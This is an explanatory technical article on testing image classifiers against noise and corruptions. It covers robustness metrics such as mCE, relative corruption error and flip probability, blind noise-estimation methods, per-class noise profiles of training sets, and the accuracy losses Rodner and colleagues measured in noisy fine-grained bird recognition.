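# Testing image classifiers against noise and domain-specific perturbations

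## Noise, perturbations and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, for instance "toucan" or "pelican". Most current classifiers are neural networks. Developers adjust the network's parameters on a training set, which consists of images with known labels, and then score it on a test set of images kept out of training. The usual score is accuracy, the share of test images labeled correctly. The error rate is the share labeled incorrectly.

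Accuracy on a test set predicts performance in use only if the images in use resemble the test images. Developers often split a single collection into a training part and a test part, so those two resemble each other by construction. In mathematical terms, both parts are samples from one probability distribution $D$ over pairs of an image $x$ and its correct label $y$, and test accuracy is an estimate of

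$$P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x)=y\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is the label that the classifier $f$ returns. A hospital with a different scanner, or a car in fog, produces images from some other distribution, and the estimate need not hold there. The loss can be large. Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, noted that accuracy is often as much as 30 to 40% lower on naturally degraded images than on clean ones.

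A perturbation is any change to an image that leaves its correct label the same. A corruption, such as blur, fog or compression, is a perturbation that degrades the image but that no adversary chose. Noise is a corruption that changes pixel values at random.

### From the scene to the file

Each stage between a scene and a stored image can degrade the image in a different way. Fog scatters some of the light before it reaches the camera, which lowers contrast. The lens then focuses the light on the sensor, and if the focus is wrong, the image is blurred. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020), which analyses a vehicle camera component by component, attributes this fault to the lens.

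The sensor is a grid of photodiodes, devices that turn incoming photons into electrical charge. Photons arrive at random, so the count at a pixel fluctuates even when the scene is still. Engineers call this shot noise, and better electronics cannot remove it. Heat in the circuits adds further fluctuations. Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Computational Photography*, explain why phone images are noisier than those from large cameras. A small sensor behind a small lens collects less light, so the phone has to amplify the signal, which also amplifies the noise. Each photodiode also sits behind a single red, green or blue filter, so the sensor's output, the raw image, holds only one colour value per pixel.

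A chip in the camera, the image signal processor, turns the raw image into a photograph. It fills in defective pixels from their neighbours and brightens the edges of the frame, where less light falls. It then estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from surrounding pixels (demosaicing) and adjusts the colours to the lighting. Noise removal, sharpening and compression follow. JPEG compression discards some detail and leaves visible artefacts. Finally, bit errors during transmission over a cable or network can produce impulse noise, which consists of scattered pixels with values far from correct.

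How a degradation looks in the final image depends on the stage at which it enters. Demosaicing mixes each pixel with its neighbours, which spreads sensor noise over small patches of the finished photograph. When researchers instead add random noise to a finished photograph, the noise stays independent from pixel to pixel. Buckler, Jayasuriya and Sampson (2017), in *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision*, built a tool that avoids this problem by running the camera's processing backwards to approximate a raw image, then forwards again with the stages and settings the experimenter selects. On a photograph of a colour chart, the reconstructed raw image differed from the real one by an average of 1.06% per pixel. The tool cannot recover all the raw data, because a sensor typically records 12 bits per pixel and an ordinary file keeps 8.

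Buckler and colleagues used this tool to switch processing stages on and off for eight vision algorithms. Only two stages, demosaicing and gamma compression, mattered for nearly all of them. Gamma compression redistributes brightness values so that dark tones take up more of the scale. A 44-layer network that sorted small photographs into ten classes had an error rate of 6.3% with the full pipeline and 7.2% with those two stages alone. Each network was retrained on images from the reduced pipeline before testing, so training and test images matched. The result therefore shows that the simpler images still contain the information a network needs. It does not show how well a network trained on ordinary photographs would handle the simpler images, which is the harder problem in practice.

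Researchers have studied some stages far more than others. In the studies Drenkow and colleagues reviewed, 25 evaluations dealt specifically with corruptions from the sensor, nine with the environment and seven with processing after capture, while 13 mixed all three. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) observe that public driving data sets for adverse conditions concentrate on weather and largely neglect faults in hardware, calibration and the camera's own software. Their fault-injection toolkit has 41 routines for cameras, each at four strengths, and also covers simultaneous faults.

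### Corruptions, adversarial perturbations and changes of subject

An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone has computed to make a particular model fail. It is often too small for a person to notice. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, contrast it with corruption by way of two formulas. Adversarial robustness is a worst case,

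$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

where $\delta$ is the change added to the image, $\|\delta\|_p$ its size and $b$ a small budget that the size may not exceed. Corruption robustness is an average over changes that were never aimed at the model. Size separates the two as well. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, easily exceeds the budgets usual in adversarial research, yet a person can often still recognise the object underneath.

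A defence against adversarial perturbations can fail at its purpose and still make a classifier more robust to everyday ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a model trained with adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attackers had already bypassed. Small everyday perturbations changed the model's predictions 41% less often than they changed the predictions of the same network without the defence.

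Images can also differ from the training set in what they depict. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of a street-sign classifier trained only on images from one country. Photographs of signs abroad can be sharp and still show symbols and languages that were not in the training set. In the wide sense, distribution shift is any difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on, which includes both this case and corruption. Drenkow and colleagues prefer to use the term only for a change in the process that generates the images. They treat corruptions, such as snow in Florida, as rare draws from an unchanged distribution.

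A test for one difference does not measure the other. Adding fog to a thousand photographs of familiar birds does not show how a classifier handles unfamiliar species. Hendrycks and Dietterich trained classifiers to recognise 25 broad types, such as "bird", from some subtypes and then tested them on others. Accuracy was noticeably lower on the new subtypes, although the images were uncorrupted. A move to a new hospital may change both the scanner and the patients, and a single accuracy figure cannot separate the two effects.

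### Testing the data and testing the model

A data-level test measures the images or labels without using the model under study. Such a test can produce a noise profile, which describes how strong the noise in a collection is, how it varies with brightness and how it is spread over images, classes and sources. The software library DataEval provides several data-level tests for engineers who evaluate AI systems. It computes statistics for each image, flags outliers and duplicates, checks how well a collection covers the expected conditions and compares training images with those from operation. According to its documentation, DataEval does not address natural or adversarial robustness.

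In a model-level test, the tester perturbs the inputs of a trained model and records how its predictions change. A data-level test, which measures the images themselves, might show that a new camera produces twice as much noise as the training images contain, but it cannot show whether a particular network will cope with the difference. Model-level results also depend on data-level measurements. If accuracy collapses under heavy noise, that finding is of little use until someone measures whether the camera ever produces noise that heavy.

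Drenkow and colleagues make a version of this second point against the standard robustness scores, which weight every corruption and strength equally even though real conditions differ widely in frequency and consequence. They suggest estimating how often each condition occurs from image metadata or from proxies such as the signal-to-noise ratio. In effect, the results of data-level tests would be used to weight model-level tests.

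Data-level tests also guard against misleading results when the training set already contains the noise used in the test, because a good score then doesn't show how the classifier would perform in unfamiliar conditions. Of 18 studies in the review that included corruptions in training, ten appeared to use the same mix of corruptions for evaluation. Controlled experiments can instead vary that overlap deliberately to study its effect. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) varies the share of noisy images in the training set, repeats the training ten times for each share, and plots accuracy on clean and noisy test images against that share.

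### Mean accuracy and corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich define the corruption robustness of a classifier as its expected accuracy over a set of corruptions $C$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

A robustness test applies a corruption $c$ to an image $x$ and checks whether the classifier's label is still correct. It then averages the results over images and corruptions, ideally weighting each corruption by its real frequency. The weights can change the result a lot. A model with 80% accuracy under blur and 40% in fog scores 60% if the two count equally, but 76% for a camera where blur is nine times as common as fog.

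In practice, researchers mostly average the test accuracies with equal weights. On that measure, the method in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) reached 93.54% on the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and 50.86% on that of TinyImageNet, a harder set, so a high score on one benchmark does not carry over to another.

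A plain average ignores the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. ImageNet-C, a benchmark of fifteen simulated corruptions at five severities, corrects for this by comparing each model with a baseline, the 2012 network AlexNet. Write $E^f_{s,c}$ for the error rate of model $f$ under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and $E^b_{s,c}$ for that of the baseline. The corruption error and its mean over all corruptions are

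$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^b_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mathrm{CE}^f_c$$

Papers usually multiply the result by 100, so the baseline scores 100, and lower scores are better. AlexNet's average error is 88.6% under Gaussian noise and 56.5% under changes of brightness. A model with 50% error on each would have a corruption error of 56 for noise and 88 for brightness. Because each error is divided by AlexNet's, a change of one percentage point in brightness error changes the mCE about 1.6 times as much as the same change in noise error.

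An mCE is hard to interpret without its baseline and formula. Any baseline can be used. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) sets the baseline error to 100%, which makes the mCE an ordinary average error rate. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 against AlexNet, but about 61 when recalculated from the same error rates with a 100% baseline. The formula also varies between publications. Drenkow and colleagues give a version that divides at each severity separately and omits the final average.

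A model can score well on mCE merely because it makes fewer errors everywhere, on clean images included. Relative corruption error removes this advantage by subtracting the clean error first. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) writes it with unambiguous brackets, here for a single corruption:

$$\mathrm{rCE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^b_{s,c}-E^b_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}$$

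Take a baseline with 20% error on clean images and 25% on corrupted ones, and a model with 10% and 20%. To keep the sums short, assume one corruption at one severity:

$$\mathrm{CE}=\frac{20}{25}=0.8,\qquad \mathrm{rCE}=\frac{20-10}{25-20}=2.0$$

The model labels 80 of 100 corrupted images correctly and the baseline labels 75, so the model is the better choice for corrupted conditions. However, corruption lowers the model's accuracy by ten percentage points and the baseline's by five. Someone choosing which of the two to deploy should compare accuracy on corrupted images, while the drop in accuracy is more useful for judging whether a new design resists corruption or is simply more accurate in general.

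In 2019 tests, ResNet-50 had a clean error of 23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%. Its mCE of 76.7 was also better than AlexNet's, but its relative mCE of 105.0 was worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the apparent progress in robustness since AlexNet had come from better overall accuracy. Larger networks of the time improved on both mCE and relative mCE. ResNeXt-101, for example, had a relative mCE of 80.1.

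Relative corruption error is a poor target on its own, because a model with 80% error on both clean and corrupted images gets a perfect score of zero. The ratio also becomes erratic when a corruption raises the baseline's error only slightly. JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error by only 17 percentage points, so SqueezeNet, a small network, has a relative error of 229 on JPEG, compared with an ordinary corruption error of 134.

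### Flip probability

Accuracy and corruption error both require correct labels. Flip probability does without them, because it compares a model's predictions with one another. Hendrycks and Dietterich build $m$ sequences of $n$ images, each starting from a clean image $x_1$ and changing it slightly from frame to frame, for instance by sliding it one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the predicted label changes:

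$$\mathrm{FP}^f=\frac{\Big|\big\{(i,t):\ f\big(x^{(i)}_{t+1}\big)\neq f\big(x^{(i)}_{t}\big)\big\}\Big|}{m\,(n-1)}$$

The numerator counts how often the label changes between frame $t$ of sequence $i$ and the next frame, and the denominator is the total number of steps between frames. Noise frames do not build on one another, so each is compared with the clean image $x_1$ instead of the previous frame. Gradual changes of scale alone flipped the prediction of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, at 15.6% of steps. Dividing a model's flip probability by AlexNet's gives its flip rate, again scaled so that AlexNet scores 100.

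How robust ResNet-50 appears depends heavily on the measure used. The scores below come from Hendrycks and Dietterich, and the two accuracies are calculated from the error rates they report.

| Measure | Question | Labels needed | ResNet-50 (AlexNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy under corruption | How often is the label right on corrupted images? | Yes | about 39% (21%) |
| mCE | How high is the error on corrupted images, compared with the baseline's? | Yes | 76.7 (100) |
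| Relative mCE | How much error does corruption add, compared with what it adds to the baseline? | Yes | 105.0 (100) |
| Mean flip rate | How often do small perturbations change the prediction, compared with the baseline? | No | 58.0 (100) |

Flip probability needs no labels, so it suits images from a new camera that nobody has annotated yet. However, a model that returns the same wrong label for every frame gets a perfect score of zero. A flip may also correct an error. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, counts the two directions separately. On the question set MMBench, low-severity perturbations turned 1.79% of answers from right to wrong and 1.05% from wrong to right. At high severity, the figures were 6.33% and 1.78%. Under mild perturbations, much of the flipping therefore cancels out in the accuracy figure, and flip probability alone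 would overstate the harm.

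## Estimating the noise in a training set

Suppose a developer inherits 20,000 labeled photographs from several websites and institutions and wants to know how noisy they are. With the cameras in hand, an engineer could calibrate each one on test scenes. Here nobody knows which cameras took the pictures, and nobody has noise-free copies. The developer has to work from each noisy image alone, which researchers call blind noise estimation. (Wrong labels, sometimes called label noise, are a separate problem.)

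Pixel values vary because of detail in the scene, such as grains of sand that differ in brightness, and because of noise, which is visible when a blank wall is photographed in poor light. An image contains only the sum of the two, and many different combinations of scene and noise would produce the same image. Every blind estimator, which has only the noisy image to work from, therefore depends on an assumption about how scenes differ from noise, and its errors are largest on images that break that assumption.

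### Photon noise and read noise

In shot noise, also called photon noise, the number of photons that reach a pixel follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance (the average squared deviation from the mean) equals its mean. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, or noise level. A pixel that collects 100 photons on average has a standard deviation of 10 photons, or 10% of the signal. With 10,000 photons, the standard deviation is 100, or 1%. Photon noise therefore grows with brightness, but more slowly than the signal.

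Read noise, which comes from the camera's circuits, is about the same at every brightness and roughly follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. The Poisson-Gaussian model combines the two. Let $x$ be the brightness a pixel would have without noise, $y$ the value that the camera records, $p$ the photon count, $a$ the amount that each photon adds to the recorded value, and $n$ the read noise, with variance $b$:

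$$y=a\,p+n,\qquad p\sim\mathrm{Poisson}(x/a),\qquad n\sim N(0,b)$$

The count $p$ has mean $x/a$ and therefore also variance $x/a$. Multiplying a quantity by $a$ multiplies its variance by $a^2$, and the variances of independent quantities add up, so

$$\mathrm{E}[y]=a\cdot\frac{x}{a}=x,\qquad \mathrm{Var}[y]=a^2\cdot\frac{x}{a}+b=ax+b$$

Notation varies between publications, so anyone comparing published parameters has to check it first. In *PoGaIN*, Bähler, El Helou and colleagues write the variance as $x/a+b^2$, because their $a$ is the reciprocal of the one above and their $b$ is a standard deviation.

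If brightness runs from 0 to 1, with $a=0.01$ and $b=0.0004$, a shadow with $x=0.04$ has a variance of 0.0008 and a noise level of 0.028. A bright area with $x=0.81$ has a variance of 0.0085 and a noise level of 0.092. The bright area has about three times as much noise, but that is 11% of the signal, compared with 71% in the shadow. This is why people notice noise mostly in dark parts of a picture.

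The model describes raw images, but $ax+b$ is higher than the measured variance near black and white, because pixel values cannot go past these limits and the noise is cut off. Some sensors also add a constant offset to every reading, which can make the fitted $b$ negative.

### Fitting the model to one image

In 2008 Alessandro Foi and colleagues published a two-stage method for finding $a$ and $b$ from a single raw image, and many later methods follow the same stages. The first stage collects pairs of local brightness and noise level. A wavelet transform splits the image into a smoothed version and a layer of fine detail, which consists almost entirely of noise in smooth parts of the scene. The program excludes pixels near edges, groups the rest so that smoothed brightness is nearly the same within each group, and computes each group's mean brightness and the standard deviation of its detail.

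The second stage fits one curve, $\sqrt{ax+b}$, to all the pairs. If the pairs were exact, two would be enough. A variance of 0.0024 at brightness 0.2 and 0.0074 at brightness 0.7 gives

$$a=\frac{0.0074-0.0024}{0.7-0.2}=0.01,\qquad b=0.0024-0.01\cdot 0.2=0.0004$$

The measured pairs scatter, so the program uses maximum likelihood to choose the $a$ and $b$ that make those pairs most probable. An image with little variation in brightness gives a poor estimate, because its pairs lie close together and many combinations of $a$ and $b$ fit them well.

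Speed matters for a large collection. *FBI-Denoiser* (Byun, Cha and Moon, 2021) reports that the usual methods take a couple of seconds for a moderately sized image. At two seconds each, 20,000 images would take about 11 hours. These methods can also fail on individual images because they run a separate optimization for each one. Byun and colleagues trained a neural network, PGE-Net, to output the two parameters directly, and they report that it is 2,000 times faster.

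PGE-Net learns from noisy images alone. Its training relies on the generalized Anscombe transformation, which, given the right noise parameters, rescales pixel values so that the noise has a variance of about 1 at every brightness. During training, the program transforms each image using the network's current estimates of these parameters, measures the variance of the resulting noise, and adjusts the network to bring that variance closer to 1. Byun and colleagues measured the variance with an older estimator that works on small patches of an image and assumes the same noise level everywhere.

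### Noise from the eigenvalues of patches

That estimator comes from *An Efficient Statistical Method for Image Noise Level Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Heng, 2015). Its program cuts the image into overlapping patches of 8 × 8 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so each patch is a list of 192 numbers, or a point in 192-dimensional space. A 512 × 512 pixel image yields 255,025 such points.

Patches from a clean image vary mostly along a few of these dimensions. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so most of the differences between patches come from a few patterns, such as a uniform change in brightness or a gradient from left to right. Independent noise spreads equally over all 192 dimensions.

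To separate the two, the program computes the covariance matrix of the patches, which records how each of the 192 numbers varies together with every other. The eigenvectors of this matrix are directions in the 192-dimensional space, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the patches along one direction. If the clean patches fill $m$ dimensions, with variances $s_1,\dots,s_m$, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected eigenvalues are

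$$\lambda_i=\begin{cases}s_i+\sigma^2 & i\le m\\ \sigma^2 & i>m\end{cases}$$

The small eigenvalues therefore give the noise variance. Nobody knows $m$ in advance, however. Chen and colleagues find it by removing the largest eigenvalue again and again until the mean of the rest equals their median. Large eigenvalues from the scene raise the mean far more than the median, whereas eigenvalues from noise alone scatter evenly around $\sigma^2$. Suppose, to keep the numbers short, that there are only six eigenvalues:

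| Eigenvalues left | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 900, 120, 40, 26, 25, 24 | 189.2 | 33 |
| 120, 40, 26, 25, 24 | 47 | 26 |
| 40, 26, 25, 24 | 28.75 | 25.5 |
| 26, 25, 24 | 25 | 25 |

The procedure stops at the last row, giving a noise variance of 25 and a noise level of 5. With real images the mean and median rarely match exactly, so a program can instead check whether as many eigenvalues lie above the mean as below it. Chen and colleagues calculate that the rule works as long as at least 67 of the 192 eigenvalues contain only noise.

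Two earlier patch methods took the smallest eigenvalue, which in this example would give 24. Chen and colleagues showed why that is too low on average. Each noise eigenvalue is itself an estimate of $\sigma^2$ from $s$ patches, with a standard deviation of about $\sigma^2\sqrt{2/s}$, and the smallest of many such estimates almost always falls below the true value. For a variance of 25 and 255,025 patches, the formula gives a standard deviation of only 0.07, much less than the scatter in the example. But the formula treats patches as independent, and neighbouring patches share most of their pixels.

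Chen and colleagues also tested the method on 100 low-light photographs of one static scene, taken with a Nikon D5200, and used the average of the 100 frames as the clean image. The true noise level was about 6 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The method's estimates were off by 0.12 on average, while those of the two earlier methods were off by 3.35 and 3.39, more than half the true value. The result is impressive, but it comes from one scene and one camera.

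### Checks against photographs with low-noise partners

Checking an estimator on a wider range of real photographs requires knowing how much noise each one contains. In *RENOIR*, Anaya and Barbu (2014) built a collection for this purpose. They photographed 120 static scenes in low light with a phone, a compact camera and a larger Canon camera. For every scene, they took a low-noise picture with a long exposure and low amplification, then one or two noisy pictures with a shorter exposure and more amplification, and then another low-noise picture.

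The second low-noise picture has two uses. If it differs too much from the first, something in the scene or the lighting has changed, and Anaya and Barbu discarded the scene. It also reveals how much noise the low-noise pictures still contain. Call the low-noise pictures $R$ and $C$ and the noisy one $N$. The scene cancels out in the difference between any two of them, and the variances of their independent noise add up, so

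$$\sigma_R^2=\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(R-C),\qquad \sigma_N^2=\mathrm{Var}(N-R)-\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(R-C)$$

If $\mathrm{Var}(R-C)$ is 18 and $\mathrm{Var}(N-R)$ is 334, each low-noise picture has a variance of 9 (a noise level of 3) and the noisy one has a variance of 325 (a noise level of 18). These are typical values for the compact camera.

Anaya and Barbu checked the formulas on photographs of a blank surface, where the noise can be measured directly. The formulas had an average error of 1.58%, compared with 36.22% for just taking the standard deviation of the difference between two pictures. The second method is least accurate when both pictures are equally noisy, because the difference then has $\sqrt2$ times the noise of either one, an overestimate of 41%.

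The single-image method of Foi and colleagues produced a noise curve that was consistently below the trusted reference, even on a smooth background of gradually changing brightness, with no edges or textures to interfere with the estimate. At high brightness, the estimated noise level was about 40% too low, so the estimated variance was little more than a third of the reference variance.

Anaya and Barbu suspected that the noise in neighbouring pixels was correlated. The wavelet step measures noise by the differences between nearby pixels, which are small if neighbours tend to deviate in the same direction. Most of the gap disappeared when they computed the differences on a half-resolution version of the image, where adjacent pixels come from points farther apart, and this supports their explanation. However, some of the correlation may have come from converting the raw files into ordinary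 greyscale images rather than from the sensor.

### Texture and processed noise

Pebbles, fur and foliage vary from pixel to pixel much as noise does, so an estimator may count this variation as noise. Ponomarenko, Gapon and colleagues (2017), in *Blind estimation of white Gaussian noise variance in highly textured images*, report that on images without flat regions, even the best methods of the time often estimated the noise variance at several times its true value. They assembled 300 nearly noise-free images, many with heavy texture, added noise of known variance, and counted the estimates that were off by more than 20%, the margin beyond which noise removal works less well.

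At a true variance of 25, one of the two smallest-eigenvalue methods missed that margin on 97 of the 300 images, while Ponomarenko and colleagues' method missed it on 23. Their method converts each 8 × 8 block into 64 frequencies, keeps the 49 with the least energy over the whole image, and estimates the noise from one of the weakest. It then discards blocks with much more energy than this noise level would explain, and repeats the estimate on the rest. The comparison did not include Chen and colleagues' method, so it does not show whether that method handles texture better than Ponomarenko and colleagues' does.

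The paper also describes its method as unusable for spatially correlated noise, which seriously limits its use on ordinary photographs. Demosaicing and enlarging an image both correlate the noise of neighbouring pixels. JPEG compression removes part of the noise along with the fine detail.

A case with two pixels shows how correlation misleads a patch method. Let each pixel have a noise variance of 25. If the noise is independent, both eigenvalues are 25. If the noise has a correlation of 0.6, they become

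$$25\,(1+0.6)=40\qquad\text{and}\qquad 25\,(1-0.6)=10$$

The larger eigenvalue now resembles one produced by the scene. A method that relies on the smaller eigenvalue would estimate the noise level as 3.2 instead of 5.

The size of the problem depends on the file format. Nakamura and Kobayashi (2019), in *Noise-Level Estimation from Single Color Image Using Correlations Between Textures in RGB*, tested estimators on raw files from a Sony camera, on PNG files converted from the raw data without lossy compression, and on the camera's own JPEG files. Twenty repeated shots at each setting gave the true noise level. When they added artificial independent noise to a clean image, all the estimators were accurate to within about 1%. On the real PNG and JPEG files, Chen and colleagues' method and another patch method failed. A good score on artificial noise is therefore weak evidence that an estimator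 will work on a collection of finished photographs. The comparison by file format is more relevant to such a collection than the Nikon test in low light, which had suggested otherwise.

Nakamura and Kobayashi's own estimator compares colours instead of neighbouring pixels. Texture usually looks much the same in the red, green and blue channels, whereas sensor noise differs between them. For each patch, the program computes $\alpha$, the average of the three channels' variances, and $\beta$, the variance of the average of the three channels. If the texture is identical in all channels, with variance $S^2$, and the noise is independent with variance $\sigma^2$, then

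$$\alpha=S^2+\sigma^2,\qquad \beta=S^2+\tfrac13\sigma^2,\qquad \sigma^2=\tfrac32(\alpha-\beta)$$

The texture variance cancels out, however large it is. For example, with a texture variance of 100 and a noise variance of 25, $\alpha$ is 125 and $\beta$ is 108.3, and the last formula returns 25. Patches with several colours violate the assumption and raise the estimate, so the program gives them less weight.

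This method still assumes that the noise in the three channels is independent. At the camera's highest amplification, Nakamura and Kobayashi measured correlations between channels of about 0.002 in raw files, −0.09 in PNG files and 0.5 in JPEG files. If the correlation is $\rho$, the formula returns $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$ instead of $\sigma^2$. The estimated variance would therefore be about 9% too high for PNG files, which is tolerable, but only half the true value for JPEG files. In their tests, no method estimated the noise in JPEG files correctly, although theirs came closest.

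Another approach trains a network on noise that has gone through a simulated camera. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Convolutional Blind Denoising of Real Photographs*, convert clean photographs back to approximate raw images and add Poisson-Gaussian noise. They then apply demosaicing, one of 201 measured brightness curves and, if required, JPEG compression at varying quality. One part of their network learns to estimate the noise level at each pixel of the resulting image, and another part uses this map to remove the noise.

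Guo and colleagues penalized underestimates of the noise more heavily during training, because an estimate that is too low leaves visible noise in the cleaned picture, while one that is too high does less harm. This is sensible for noise removal, but using the map to survey a data set could make the images look noisier than they are.

### A noise profile by class and source

The developer groups estimates for single images to form a noise profile. RENOIR provides a small example, grouped by camera. Noise levels are for the noisy pictures, on a scale from 0 to 255, and ISO is the camera's amplification setting.

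| Camera | Sensor size (mm) | ISO | Average noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canon T3i | 22.3 × 14.9 | 3200 or 6400 | 11.7 |
| Canon S90 (compact) | 7.4 × 5.6 | 640 or 1000 | 18.3 |
| Xiaomi Mi3 (phone) | 4.7 × 3.5 | 1600 or 3200 | 19.2 |

On average, the camera with the largest sensor had the least noise, even at the highest ISO settings, but individual images varied widely. The phone produced both the noisiest picture in the collection and the least noisy picture in the noisy set, so the noise level of a single image does not reliably indicate which camera took it. Differences in noise within an image can be more informative. In image forensics, Lyu uses local noise estimates to find regions pasted in from another photograph.

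In a training set, the most useful comparison is between classes. Imagine 1,000 photographs of toucans and 1,000 of pelicans from two sources: wildlife cameras with a noise level of 12 and a press archive with a noise level of 4. If 900 of the toucans come from the wildlife cameras and 900 of the pelicans from the archive, the class averages are

$$\text{toucan: }0.9\cdot12+0.1\cdot4=11.2,\qquad \text{pelican: }0.1\cdot12+0.9\cdot4=4.8$$

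A classifier trained on this set could learn to label grainy pictures as toucans. Ordinary test accuracy would not reveal the mistake if the test images came from the same collection, because the same shortcut works there. The profile reveals the risk and identifies the images that can be used to check for it. A classifier that relied on noise would tend to mislabel the 100 toucans from the archive and the 100 pelicans from the wildlife cameras. If the developer keeps these images out of training and the classifier is much less accurate on them than on other images, it is probably relying on noise or on something else that differs between the sources.

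Comparing classes within each source helps to find the cause of a gap. In the example, the gap disappears, so the source caused it. If toucans still looked noisier than pelicans within the archive, the likely explanations would be that photographers shot the toucans in dim forest with more amplification, or that the estimator counted leaves as noise. Estimates from flat parts of the pictures, such as sky or blurred background, can distinguish between the two.

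Brightness can also create a false difference. Under the Poisson-Gaussian model, a dark picture from a given camera at a given setting has less noise than a bright one. For raw images, the developer should compare $a$ and $b$, or compare noise levels at equal brightness. For finished photographs, the developer should compare noise levels at equal brightness, because gamma compression stretches the dark tones and the noise in them, so the variance no longer follows $ax+b$.

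Resizing also changes the noise estimate. Averaging each block of 6 × 6 pixels into one, as Ponomarenko and colleagues did to obtain clean images, reduces the standard deviation of independent noise to a sixth. Most classifiers work on shrunken images, and the noise that matters for training is whatever remains after shrinking, so an estimate from the full-size file describes the camera better than it describes the network's input.

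Averaging over many images reduces random errors in the noise estimates. If the estimates for individual images scatter randomly by 20%, the average over 1,000 images scatters by only about 0.6%. Averaging does not reduce an error that JPEG compression causes in every file. Two sources that saved their files at different JPEG qualities can therefore show a clear, statistically significant difference in estimated noise even if their cameras were identical, so the developer should record the format and compression quality next to each estimate and compare only images that match in both.

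## Recognition when training and test images differ in noise

A noise profile describes the images a developer already has, but the images the classifier later receives may be noisier because the camera is cheaper or the light is worse. In *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild*, Rodner, Simon and colleagues (2016) measured how much such a difference reduces accuracy in fine-grained recognition, the task of telling apart similar classes such as bird species.

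Their main data set, CUB-200-2011, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species, and they repeated some tests on flowers and pets. They took three networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on the birds. They then cropped the test photographs to the bird, resized them to fit the network and added noise, which was almost absent from the training photographs.

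On the original test photographs, VGG19 labeled 81.3% of the birds correctly, GoogLeNet 77.8% and AlexNet 62.6%. Pepper noise that set 4% of the pixels to zero lowered accuracy by 20% for AlexNet and GoogLeNet and by 10% for VGG19, although a person hardly notices the change. Among the types of Gaussian noise, brightness noise lowered accuracy the most and color saturation noise the least. Brightness noise with a standard deviation of 16 on a scale from 0 to 255 lowered AlexNet's accuracy on the flowers from 87.0% to 43.6%.

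Independent noise in red, green and blue did somewhat less harm at the same setting, at least partly because it adds less noise to brightness. Brightness is the average of the three channels, so independent noise of 16 in each produces brightness noise of only $16/\sqrt3$, or about 9.

Shrinking an image reduces its noise. Rodner and colleagues added noise after resizing, so their stronger settings represent a very noisy camera. A noise level of 16 may look ordinary next to RENOIR's low-light phone pictures, but those were full-size.

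They blamed the losses on the mismatch between clean training images and noisy test images, and advised developers to train on images with the same noise level as those the network will classify in use. They inferred this from the losses, without comparing networks trained at several noise levels.

### Predicting sensitivity from the gradient

Some images are far more sensitive to noise than others. Rodner and colleagues found a way to estimate the sensitivity of a single image without adding any noise to it. Let $f$ be one output of the network, such as the score for "pelican", and let $g_i$ be the gradient for pixel value $i$, meaning the change in $f$ per unit change in that value. If the noise $n_i$ is small, the network behaves almost linearly:

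$$f(z+n)-f(z)\approx\sum_i g_i n_i$$

Each term has variance $g_i^2\sigma^2$ when the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the variances of independent terms add up, so

$$\mathrm{Var}[f]\approx\sigma^2\sum_i g_i^2=\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$$

For an image with three pixel values whose gradients are 0.03, −0.04 and 0, the squared gradient norm is $0.0009+0.0016=0.0025$. Noise with $\sigma=4$ gives an output variance of $16\cdot0.0025=0.04$, or a standard deviation of 0.2.

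The formula also applies when $f$ is the top class's lead over the runner-up. If the lead is 0.3, the noise has to lower $f$ by 1.5 standard deviations to change the label, which happens about 7% of the time. Doubling the noise to $\sigma=8$ raises that to about 23%.

A real input has roughly 150,000 pixel values, but a single backward pass through the network, as used in training, gives all the gradients. To check the formula, Rodner and colleagues perturbed each bird photograph ten times and compared the spread of AlexNet's outputs with the prediction. The two correlated strongly for small perturbations and less well for large ones, where the linear approximation becomes inaccurate. Ten copies also determine a standard deviation only to within about 24%.

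The photographs most sensitive to noise tended to show low-contrast objects, while the least sensitive often had distinctive colour patterns. The network classified the sensitive images with high confidence when they were clean, but noise with $\sigma=1$ changed their scores considerably.

### Noise augmentation after 2016

Augmentation means altering training images at random so that the model learns from more varied inputs. Rodner and colleagues tried one form of augmentation and also tried smoothing the test images before classification. Both methods helped with strong noise but lowered accuracy on clean images. In a short summary of the paper, they concluded that augmentation and pre-processing "are no solutions".

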